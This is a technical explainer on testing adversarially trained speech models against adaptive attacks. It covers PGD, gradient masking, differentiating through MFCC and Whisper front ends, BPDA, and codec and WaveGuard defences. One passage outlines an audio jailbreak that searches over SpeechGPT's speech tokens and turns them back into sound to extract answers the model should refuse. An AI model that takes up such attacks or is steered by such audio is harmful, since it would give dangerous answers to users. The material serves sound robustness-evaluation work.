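# Testing adversarially trained audio models against adaptive attacks

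## What adversarial training promises and what a test of it must show

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. Most of the early research concerned image classifiers, but speech models have the same weakness. For example, a person hears an ordinary sentence with a little noise, while the model transcribes a completely different sentence. Adversarial training is the best-known remedy. Developers attack the model during training and train it on the perturbed inputs, so that small perturbations stop misleading it. They then usually publish a robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs the model still handles correctly under a stated attack and a stated limit on the perturbation. That figure depends on the attack as much as on the model, because a weak attack makes almost any model look robust.

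### From waveform to output

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that takes 16,000 samples a second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A front end, which is fixed signal processing with no learned weights, cuts this waveform into short frames (50 a second in DeepSpeech) and describes each frame by its frequency content. The speech encoder, a neural network, turns the frames into representations that the rest of the system uses.

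The next steps depend on the task. A DeepSpeech-style recogniser gives every frame a probability for each character and for a blank symbol. A decoder then looks for the most likely phrase, merging repeated characters and then dropping the blanks. A speaker recogniser condenses the whole recording into one vector and compares it with stored voices to identify the speaker. An audio language model feeds the representations and a text prompt into a language model, which writes an answer.

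The attacker's aim depends on what the model outputs. Attacks on a speech recogniser try to make it transcribe the wrong words. In a targeted attack, the recogniser must produce a phrase that the attacker chose. In an untargeted attack, any serious error is enough; *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) counts an attack as successful once the character error between the two transcripts passes a threshold. With a speaker recogniser, the attacker wants to pass for somebody else or to go unrecognised. With an audio language model, the attacker wants a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse to give. The same methods apply in all these cases, and the attacker only has to change the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct one or from the one the attacker wants.

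Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong phrases for each, and got an undefended model, DeepSpeech, to output exactly the chosen phrase every time. They had the model's weights and fed it the sound file directly, without a loudspeaker and microphone. They computed the gradient, which measures how a small change to each audio sample affects the loss, by working back from the transcript through the network and the front end to the waveform.

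### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the min-max form that most later work uses. For *n* training examples it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_k+\delta),\,y_k\big)$$

Here *x*ₖ is one training input, *y*ₖ its correct label, *f* the model, *θ* its weights and *L* the loss. *S* is the set of perturbations *δ* that the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging perturbation in *S*, which the attacker tries to find. The developer chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average.

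For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). With a budget under which no sample may move by more than *ε*, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within *ε* of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every sample by a fixed step *α*, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so that the loss rises.
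4. Clip any sample that has strayed more than *ε* from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

For a targeted attack, the loss measures the distance to the attacker's chosen output, and the attack steps in the direction that reduces it. During training, the developer runs this loop on each batch, then makes an ordinary weight update on the perturbed batch. Seven rounds of PGD add seven gradient computations to every update, which is a reason to keep the training attack short.

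Danskin's theorem supports the procedure by showing that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for improving the outer objective. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues based their argument on experiments, in which the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

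### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

If the inner maximum is small for some input, the model is guaranteed to resist every perturbation of that input within the budget. But the loss has many separate peaks, and nobody can normally compute its exact maximum for a large network. Each run of PGD climbs to one peak. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found similar final losses, which suggests that other gradient methods will not do much better. They granted that rare, higher peaks could still exist.

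A successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none does, because a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured on a test set is therefore an upper bound on the true value for that set at a given budget. Measured attack success rate and word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) rise as attacks do more damage, so they are lower bounds on the worst case.

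The gap is clear on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its accuracy was 50.0% against the same seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step one.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that counts an input as robust only if all four fail. It lowered the Mądry CIFAR10 model's robust accuracy from a published 47.04% to 44.04%. Across 49 image models, the result was lower than the published figure in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13. Several of those 13 defences ended near zero. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed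 Attack Ensembles*, assembled another set of attacks automatically and improved on the best known attack result for 29 of 45 leading image defences. Newer attacks keep lowering the upper bound on robustness, though the Mądry model's three-point drop was small compared with the drops for some other defences.

Occasionally a proof provides a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the published robust accuracy was 96.38%. AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, and a mathematical certificate guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, below the published figure. Most models have no certificate, so the only way to check an upper bound is to run a stronger attack.

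### Threat models and decibels

A robustness claim means little unless it comes with a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to make the model output a chosen transcript. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker may use weights and gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the replies. The usual limit on capability is the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the principle in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. An attack that exceeds the threat model's limits, such as one that uses twice the stated budget, can be informative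 but does not refute the robustness claim.

Audio researchers state budgets in several units, which makes their results hard to compare. The simplest is the one in the PGD recipe above, the L-infinity bound *ε* on any single sample. Carlini and Wagner express the loudest point of the perturbation relative to the loudest point of the speech:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

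A fixed bound *ε* allows a much larger perturbation, relative to the speech, in quiet recordings than in loud ones. If the bound is 100 on 16-bit samples and a sentence's largest sample is 10,000, the perturbation is at most 20 log₁₀(100/10,000) = −40 dB. If the speaker stands further away and the largest sample is only 2,000, the same bound allows −26 dB, which is five times as large relative to the voice. Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech needed −31 dB on average, about 2.8% of the speech peak, which they compared to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking.

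Other papers report a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares average power and has the opposite sign, so a higher number means a fainter perturbation. Speech has pauses and soft sounds, so its average level is well below its peak, whereas PGD's signed steps tend to push most samples of the perturbation close to the limit. Suppose the sentence with a peak of 10,000 has a root-mean-square level of 1,500 and the perturbation is at plus or minus 100 nearly throughout. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 20 log₁₀(1,500/100), or about 23.5 dB. A reader who mistook the peak measure's −40 dB for a 40 dB signal-to-noise ratio would think the attack far quieter than it is.

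### Which attack the tester runs

Even within one threat model, a tester can still choose a weak attack. A non-adaptive attack is one designed for other models and run unchanged, often with default settings. In a transfer attack, the tester computes the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and feeds the perturbed audio to the target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the finished defence and run against the defended model itself.

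The choice can decide the outcome. Mądry and colleagues tried several attacks on their CIFAR10 network, always with a budget of 8:

| Attack | Where the gradients came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Same architecture, ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Separately trained copy of the network | 64.2% |
| One gradient step | The network itself | 56.1% |
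| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

A tester who had only the perturbations from the ordinary model would have concluded that attacks lower the network's accuracy by about one point, when they actually lower it by more than forty. Transfer attacks reasonably model an outsider without access to the weights, and they have a diagnostic use discussed below. But they can badly overstate worst-case robustness, especially when the surrogate had no adversarial training.

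A test described as adaptive can still overstate a defence's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. Almost all of these defences already came with an adaptive evaluation, but in many cases the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what breaking the new one would require.

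One of the thirteen was a detector for adversarial speech. It transcribed the opening portion of a recording separately and flagged the recording if the result differed from the same portion of the full transcript. The developers had tested it against attackers who guessed where the recording would be cut. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a loss that covered several possible cuts at once, and according to Hussain and colleagues, the resulting attack fooled the detector every time. In 2021, Hussain and colleagues still found that many proposed defences for speech recognition had never been tested against a thorough adaptive attack.

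### When the gradients mislead

Most strong attacks follow gradients, so a defence can pass a test by making its gradients missing, useless or too noisy. This is called gradient masking, and it makes gradient attacks fail even though adversarial inputs still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masking, with causes that fell into three groups. Under the threat model each defence's developers had chosen, the paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

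*Shattered gradients* come from operations with no usable slope, such as rounding, or from numerical instability. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers' attack left the model with 50% accuracy on CIFAR10, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% with the same budget.

*Stochastic gradients* arise when the defence makes random choices at every run, so a gradient computed from one run reflects only that run's choices. A defence that randomly resized and padded images kept 32.8% accuracy under its developers' strongest attack, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

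*Vanishing or exploding gradients* appear when a defence passes the input through a network many times. The gradient is then a product of many slopes, which shrinks towards zero or grows out of control. PixelDefend cleaned images step by step with a generative model, and its accuracy under attack dropped from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Much of this work relied on two tools. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real defence in the forward pass and a differentiable substitute in the backward pass. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the attack's gradient over many random draws of the defence.

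Masking can also happen by accident. Croce and Hein point out that when a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. One CIFAR10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under their gradient attack on that loss, but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack bundle. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work far better.

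A tester can look for several signs of gradient masking. A single gradient step may do more damage than many steps, or random search may find adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss. Attacks may also fall short of complete success even with an unlimited perturbation budget, and Athalye and colleagues add that success should rise with the budget. An attack without access to the model's gradients should not beat one that has them, and transfer attacks can check this. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack, but only 67% under perturbations transferred from another model. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training without the encoding kept at the same budget. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network was never trained on the perturbations it was supposed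 to resist.

Athalye and colleagues found no gradient masking in PGD-based adversarial training, and their attacks did not reduce its robustness below the published claims. They noted, however, that training on one kind of perturbation gives only limited protection against others. Adversarial training that saves compute by using a weak attack, such as a single gradient step, deserves more suspicion. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can learn to distort the gradient around each input. They also warn that testing with the training attack is likely to overstate robustness, even when that attack was the strongest available.

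## Speech features that seemed to block gradients

In January 2018, two groups of researchers took opposite views on whether an attacker can compute a gradient through a speech recogniser's front end to the waveform. An attacker who can't must use another method. Both groups attacked models that read mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which compactly describe the frequency content of each frame.

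### A search and a gradient attack

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, described the layers that compute the spectrogram and the MFCCs as not differentiable, and concluded that the gradient attacks developed for images did not directly apply. They instead used a genetic algorithm, a search method that needs no derivatives. Their attacker knows nothing about the model's design or weights and can only submit a sound file and read the probability the model gives to each word.

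The search begins with copies of the recording, each with random noise added to some of its samples. It scores each copy by the probability the model gives the attacker's word, picks parents, favoring high scores, mixes pairs of them into new copies and occasionally adds fresh noise. It stops when the attacker's word becomes the model's top answer, or after 500 rounds. The noise changes only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample moves by more than 255.

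The target was a small convolutional network that recognises single spoken words such as "yes" and "stop" with 90% accuracy. Alzantot and colleagues took 50 one-second clips of each of ten words and tried to make the network label each clip as each of the other nine words, for 4,500 attempts. The attack succeeded in 87% of them, with a median time of 37 seconds. Untargeted attacks always succeeded. When 23 people listened to 1,500 successful adversarial clips, they chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time.

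This is good evidence of what an attacker can do with the model's scores but not its weights. The 13% of attempts that failed are only weak evidence of robustness because, as Alzantot and colleagues acknowledged, some might have succeeded with a larger noise limit or more rounds. They also expected that an attacker with the weights could do better, and suggested computing a perturbation on the MFCCs and converting the altered MFCCs back into sound, but they did not try this.

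Carlini and Wagner did not need to convert anything back, because their gradients reached the raw samples. They solved

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

where *x* is the recording, *δ* the perturbation, *t* the target phrase, *c* a weight and *τ* a ceiling on how loud the perturbation may be. The loss *ℓ* is the connectionist temporal classification loss with which developers train such recognisers. It is the negative logarithm of the target phrase's probability, summed over every way of spreading its characters across the frames. Each time the attack found a solution, Carlini and Wagner lowered *τ* and continued, for up to 5,000 steps.

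The attack succeeded 100% of the time, but the size of the perturbations varied widely. They averaged −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB, and increased by about 0.1 dB for each extra character in the target phrase. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when ten were generated at once.

A single gradient step was not enough to make the model output a chosen phrase. The loss dropped at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the non-linearity of the MFCCs and the recurrent network that processes them. The gradient was therefore usable but accurate only over a short distance, so the attacker had to recompute it many times.

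The difference between 87% and 100% doesn't measure how much having a gradient helps, because the models, tasks and noise limits all differed. Carlini and Wagner's result does show that MFCCs don't block gradients.

### The derivative at each step

The attack code that Carlini and Wagner published includes a copy of DeepSpeech's feature extraction, rewritten in the machine-learning library TensorFlow "so that we can differentiate through it". The current version supports a later DeepSpeech release than the one in the paper, but it sets out each operation:

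| Step | What the code does | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emphasis | Subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample | Constant |
| Framing | Copies out 512 samples, starting every 320 samples | Constant; a sample in two frames adds up both gradients |
| Window | Multiplies each frame by fixed weights (a Hamming window) | Constant |
| Fourier transform | Converts each frame to frequencies | Constant |
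| Power | Squares each magnitude and divides by 512 | Exists everywhere; zero where a frequency is exactly silent |
| Mel filters | Takes weighted sums over neighbouring frequencies | Constant |
| Logarithm | Adds about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, then takes the natural logarithm | One divided by the filter output; enormous near silence |
| Cosine transform | Takes weighted sums of the logarithms and keeps 26 | Constant |

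The next two steps rescale the coefficients by fixed factors and replace the first coefficient with the logarithm of the frame's total energy. Both steps are also differentiable. The tiny number added before the logarithm keeps it defined when the frame is silent. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole front end is the product of the derivatives of its steps, and TensorFlow computes it automatically.

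Xu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *HASP*, derived such a product by hand. They wanted to protect phone users from eavesdropping software by adding noise that disrupts its transcripts, and reported an average word error rate of 84.55%. Their formulas omit the logarithm between the mel filters and the cosine transform, so they are not a safe guide to reproducing standard MFCCs.

Features can be differentiable without being invertible, though the two properties are easy to confuse. The front end discards information, including the phase of every frequency, so nobody can recover the exact waveform from MFCCs. A gradient attack doesn't require recovering it, because the attacker starts from a known waveform and only has to compute how the features change when a sample changes.

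### When only the code is broken

In version 0.5, DeepSpeech switched to computing its MFCCs with a compiled C++ operation. A developer who wanted to attack the new version explained in a GitHub issue, reposted as Lightrun's *C++ MFCC implementation*, that the operation had no registered gradient, so TensorFlow could not pass a gradient through it. The derivative still existed mathematically, but the code to compute it was missing.

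The model that Alzantot and colleagues attacked also ran in TensorFlow, so they may have met the same obstacle, although they described it as a property of the layers. Gradients are also lost whenever a program computes features outside the training library, for example in NumPy (a numerical library that doesn't record operations for differentiation) or in a separate command-line tool. An evaluator can restore the gradients by rewriting the operation inside the library or by supplying the missing derivative. Some front ends already have rewritten versions. For example, Lhotse, a speech-data library, provides the Kaldi recognition toolkit's feature extraction as layers for PyTorch, another training library.

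Rounding has no useful derivative, however it is rewritten. Carlini and Wagner's attack optimises fractional sample values, but a sound file stores whole numbers, so the code rounds the samples when it saves the file. This changes each sample by at most half a unit, which is usually too small to matter, but the only way to be sure is to reload the saved file and transcribe it.

### Zero gradients in quiet parts of a recording

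Many newer models use log-mel features, which leave out the cosine transform. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is a common source of both the features and the encoder behind them. Its published code takes 16,000 samples a second and cuts them into windows of 400 samples, with a new window every 160, which gives 100 frames a second. It then applies a Fourier transform and 80 or 128 mel filters. If *m* is the output of one filter in one frame, which the code calls a mel value, the remaining steps are

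$$s=\log_{10}\max(m,\,10^{-10}),\qquad s'=\max(s,\;s_{\max}-8),\qquad \text{feature}=\frac{s'+4}{4}$$

where *s*max is the largest *s* in the audio passed to the function. The first maximum puts a floor under the logarithm. The second cuts off everything more than 8 below the loudest value. Since *m* measures power, 8 units of log₁₀ equal 80 dB, and the documentation in Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram* gives the same range.

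Suppose the loudest mel value in a recording is 10. Its logarithm is 1, so the cut-off lies at −7:

| Mel value *m* | After the floor | After the cut-off | Feature | Slope of the feature with respect to *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | −1 | −1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −6 | −6 | −0.50 | about 109,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | −8 | −7 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | −10 | −7 | −0.75 | 0 |

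The last two rows have a zero gradient and the same feature value, −0.75. In the last row, the floor and the cut-off each remove the gradient, though the cut-off alone would be enough in a recording this loud. The floor sets the minimum only when the loudest mel value is below 0.01, as in a very faint recording.

These zeros are correct for small changes, since raising the mel value of 10⁻⁸ by half does not change the encoder's input. But an attacker with a larger budget can push the value past the cut-off of 10⁻⁷, and the local gradient does not show this. If noise from the attack's random starting point raises it to 10⁻⁶, the feature rises to −0.50 and the slope jumps to about 109,000. Quiet sounds just above the cut-off are the most sensitive to added power.

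The cut-off also links distant parts of the recording. Before scaling, all the clipped features are exactly 8 below the loudest mel value, so they change when it does. PyTorch therefore sends their gradients to that value. A rewritten front end that treats the cut-off as a fixed number loses this part of the gradient, even though its output on unaltered audio is identical.

A Whisper-style front end is still differentiable despite all this. In ordinary speech, many mel values lie above the cut-off, and each sample contributes to two or three frames. Gradients are most likely to be blocked in long silences. In digital silence, the power step already has a zero derivative, so an attack that starts from an unperturbed silent stretch never changes it. Evaluators should start from random noise within the budget and repeat the attack from several starting points. They can also replace the two max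 operations with smooth curves in the backward pass only, which is a form of BPDA.

### Checking a rewritten front end

A differentiable copy of a front end is useful only if it matches the original. In the GitHub issue about DeepSpeech, the developer compared the compiled operation with a TensorFlow version on the same frame of the same recording. The spectrograms agreed to about five significant digits, but the MFCCs differed. The first coefficient was −9.54 in the original and −16.39 in the copy, and the second was 0.70 in the original and 3.15 in the copy. Because the spectrograms matched, the error had to be in a later step, either the mel filters, the logarithm or the cosine transform. Comparing only the final coefficients would not have narrowed down the source of the mismatch.

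Padding causes subtler differences. *The differences between OpenAI and whisper.cpp in generating log_mel_spectrograms*, a GitHub discussion, compares Whisper with a C++ re-implementation and traces two stages of padding in the original. The log-mel function can append silence, and the Fourier step pads the signal again. Whisper's transcription routine always appends 30 seconds of silence (480,000 samples). It also computes the features of a long recording all at once, so a loud sound in the first minute can set the cut-off for quiet speech in the fifth. An evaluator who computes features separately for each 30-second segment gets a different cut-off and attacks a slightly different system.

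A sound check has four parts:

1. Feed the same waveforms to both versions and compare the results after each stage. Include loud speech, near-silence and recordings of awkward lengths.
2. Compare the model's outputs as well as the features, since a small mismatch in the features can still change a transcript.
3. Test the gradient numerically. Raise one sample slightly, lower it by the same amount, and divide the difference in the loss by the distance between the two. Away from the floor and the cut-off, the result should agree with the computed gradient.
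4. Save the adversarial recording, reload it and score it with the original, unmodified system.

The fourth part catches errors that the others miss, provided the scoring uses the original front end. The last step in Carlini and Wagner's instructions is to transcribe the saved file, which is a good test of the rounding. But the transcription script loads the same rewritten features as the attack, so it would not reveal a difference between those features and DeepSpeech's own.

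### Speech tokens and the SpeechGPT attack

Some audio language models do contain a step that blocks the gradient. SpeechGPT, for example, reads speech as a sequence of discrete tokens. A speech encoder called HuBERT turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, and a clustering step replaces the vector with the number of the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. If the codebook had just two entries, at 0 and 1, values of 0.30 and 0.45 would both become token 0, and 0.51 would become token 1. As with any rounding, the slope is zero on both sides of 0.5 and undefined at the jump, and rewriting the code cannot change this.

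Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, searched over the tokens instead, to make SpeechGPT answer requests it is supposed to refuse. They kept the tokens of a spoken request, added others, and repeatedly tried replacements for the added tokens, keeping those that brought the model closer to the answer they wanted. Then they turned the sequence back into sound and adjusted the noise in it until the tokeniser returned the intended tokens. The attack therefore produced audio that the real system could take as input.

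Ma and colleagues call this a white-box attack, but their attacker lacks the model's weights and gradients, which white-box access normally includes. The attacker does have the tokeniser, the prompt format, the loss value for each attempt and the component that turns tokens back into sound, which is far more than an ordinary user has.

Their average attack success rate was 0.89, against 0.23 for the same requests spoken aloud. (The paper's text gives 0.30 for the spoken requests, but the six categories in its table average 0.23.) The test had only ten questions in each of six categories, and the judging was mostly manual. One category has a success rate of 0.95, which is impossible with one attempt at each of ten questions, so it is unclear what the researchers counted. Still, these details can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.89 and 0.23.

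Tokens thus ruled out the simplest gradient attack but gave little protection against a search. A full white-box attacker could also use the distances between HuBERT's vector and the codebook entries. These distances vary smoothly, so their gradient can steer the sound towards a chosen token even though the final choice of token has no useful gradient.

### Testing a hardened encoder

The most convenient way to test an adversarially trained speech encoder is to perturb the log-mel features directly, skipping the front end. The result is hard to interpret because a limit on the features does not correspond to any limit on the sound. In the Whisper-style example, the quiet mel value of 10⁻⁸ gives a feature of −0.75. Raising it to 10⁻⁴, still 50 dB below the loudest value, moves the feature to 0, a shift of 0.75 in features that span a range of 2. A faint sound can produce this shift, but a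 feature-space test with a limit of 0.1 per feature would exclude it.

A feature-space test can also understate robustness. Neighbouring frames share samples, so an attacker who works on the waveform cannot set their features independently. Perturbed features may therefore correspond to no possible waveform, and an encoder that fails on them might do better against real audio. The test alone does not show whether it overstates or understates robustness. Likewise, if the developer perturbed only features during training, the encoder was trained on inputs that only partly overlap with those an audio attacker can send.

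Losing the gradient at the front end can only make an encoder look more robust than it is. If the evaluation code treats a missing gradient as zero, every signed step of PGD has size zero, and the attack returns its random starting noise. Most encoders tolerate a little random noise, so the measured robust accuracy will be close to the accuracy on clean speech. To check for this fault, the evaluator can run the same attack, through the same front end and with the same budget, on an encoder without adversarial training. Carlini and Wagner's results show how badly an undefended recogniser should perform under a working white-box attack. If the undefended encoder also stays accurate, the attack is probably broken, and the adversarially trained encoder's score is not yet evidence of robustness to adversarial audio.

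## Compression as a defence, from MP3 to neural codecs

MP3 and similar formats make sound files smaller by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. A codec is the program that compresses the sound and restores it for playback. Faint adversarial perturbations resemble the detail that codecs discard, so several groups have tried passing every recording through a codec before the model receives it. This is a form of purification, which means removing perturbations from the input, and it needs no retraining. It looked almost perfect in early tests, which used attacks that did not take the codec into account.

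### MP3 and AMR against an attack that ignored them

In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) presented an interactive tool for attacking DeepSpeech and trying out two defences, MP3 compression and AMR (Adaptive Multi-Rate), a speech codec. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make five adversarial versions of each of 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, with a randomly chosen target phrase for each version. They then compressed the 500 adversarial recordings and transcribed them.

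| Defence | Word error rate, no attack | Word error rate, attack | Targeted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% | 92.45% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% | 0% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

Compression looked so promising because of the results in the last column, which counts an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the chosen phrase exactly. One wrong letter makes it a failure. But after MP3 compression, the attacked recordings still had almost twice the word error rate of clean ones. The attacker could no longer choose the words but could still spoil the transcript. AMR repaired more of the damage but raised the word error rate on clean speech by 12 percentage points.

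Das and colleagues acknowledged that their attacker did not know about the codec. They explained that an adaptive version of the attack was extremely slow and often failed to converge, but they published no measurements of this. Failure to converge may mean only that the attacker's gradient was poor, which is likely with codecs because they round numbers and usually run as compiled code outside the training library.

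### BPDA and the straight-through estimator

Let *g* be the defence, *f* the model, *L* the loss and *z* = *g*(*x*) the sound that the model receives. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(f(z))\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The matrix *J* contains the slope of every output sample of the defence with respect to every input sample. When the defence rounds, these slopes are zero almost everywhere, so multiplying by *J* removes the useful gradient from the model.

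BPDA leaves the forward pass alone and replaces *J* in the backward pass with the slopes of a differentiable substitute for *g*. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Its matrix drops out of the formula:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z))\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This special case is the straight-through estimator. In code, the attacker can write the defence as

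$$C(x) = \text{stop\_grad}\big(g(x)-x\big) + x$$

where stop_grad tells the library to treat the bracket as a constant. The value of *C*(*x*) is exactly *g*(*x*), but its slope is 1.

Suppose a defence rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 10, and the attacker's loss is (*z* − 20)², where *z* is the rounded value the model receives. A sample of 12 reaches the model as 10. The true slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient attack never changes the sample. The straight-through estimator gives 2 × (10 − 20) = −20, so the attacker raises the sample. After four steps of 1, the sample is 16, the defence rounds it to 20, and the attack has succeeded. The estimator works because the rounded value rises with the input, although in jumps.

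Suppose the defence only delays the recording by one sample, so that (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄) becomes (0, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃). The attacker wants to increase the model's score, *z*₁ − *z*₂ + *z*₃ − *z*₄. Using the straight-through estimator, the attacker raises *x*₁ and *x*₃ by 1 and lowers *x*₂ and *x*₄ by 1, which should increase the score by 4. But the model receives the changes (0, +1, −1, +1), so each such step lowers the score by 3.

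A delay offers no protection, because it is differentiable and an attacker who used a one-sample delay as the substitute would raise the score by 3 per step. The example shows how a harmless misalignment can make a defence look robust to BPDA. Longer delays have the same effect at lower frequencies. At 16,000 samples a second, a shift of eight samples inverts a 1,000 Hz tone.

### Comparing transcripts before and after a transformation

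WaveGuard, by Hussain and colleagues, detects attacks by transcribing each recording twice, once as it arrives and once after a transformation *g*. It flags the recording if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. A clean recording should keep roughly the same transcript after a small distortion, while an adversarial one should lose the attacker's phrase.

Three of the five transformations tested are simple. They round the samples more coarsely, lower the sampling rate and restore it, or filter out high and low frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion computes a mel spectrogram, discards the phase, estimates a new one and turns the result back into sound. Linear predictive coding (LPC), a classic speech-coding technique, describes each short window by a filter that imitates the vocal tract, then passes random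 noise through the filter.

The five detectors were right 98.5% to 100% of the time against Carlini and Wagner's original attack, and 83% to 92% of the time against a universal perturbation, a single noise designed to garble any sentence rather than produce a particular phrase.

Hussain and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack. To escape detection, a recording must produce the attacker's phrase both with and without the transformation, so the attack added the losses for both cases. Using the straight-through estimator, it succeeded against rounding and filtering with small perturbations, needed large ones against resampling, and failed against mel inversion and LPC. As in the delay example, the likely reason is that the samples no longer line up with the original ones. Mel inversion and LPC produce speech that sounds similar, but with new phase or driving noise.

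They therefore wrote differentiable versions of three transformations in TensorFlow. For resampling, they used TensorFlow's interpolation. For mel inversion, they chained the Fourier transform, the mel filters and the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which estimates phase by repeated correction. For LPC, they solved for each window's filter in TensorFlow and fixed the random seed so that the attacker knew the exact noise the defence would use. The attack used the original transformations in the forward pass and the differentiable versions only in the backward pass, as in BPDA.

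The results below are for DeepSpeech on 100 recordings. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial recording a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The loudness column uses Carlini and Wagner's peak measure.

| Transformation | Starting limit per sample | Final perturbation (average peak) | Loudness | Attacker's exact phrase after transformation | AUC |
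|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.77 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.92 |
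| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |

Without a defence, the attack needed a peak noise level of 81. Hussain and colleagues concluded that mel inversion and LPC force an adaptive attacker to use clearly audible noise, at least 25 times the undefended level. They recommended mel inversion because it also caught the most attacks at very low false-alarm rates.

This is a much better test than the one in *ADAGIO*, and the claim is suitably limited, since both defences fail at the highest budget. But the attack may have been weak. With a limit of 500 and mel inversion in place, only 34% of recordings gave the attacker's phrase before the transformation, whereas the ordinary attack succeeds on every recording with a sixth of that budget. The attack's two goals may conflict, or the gradient through many rounds of phase estimation may have misdirected the search. Hussain and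 colleagues always weighted the two losses equally, so their figures don't show which explanation is right. Their adaptive attacks were also all targeted. An untargeted attack is probably easier, because it needs only two wrong transcripts that agree with each other.

### Constant and variable bit rates

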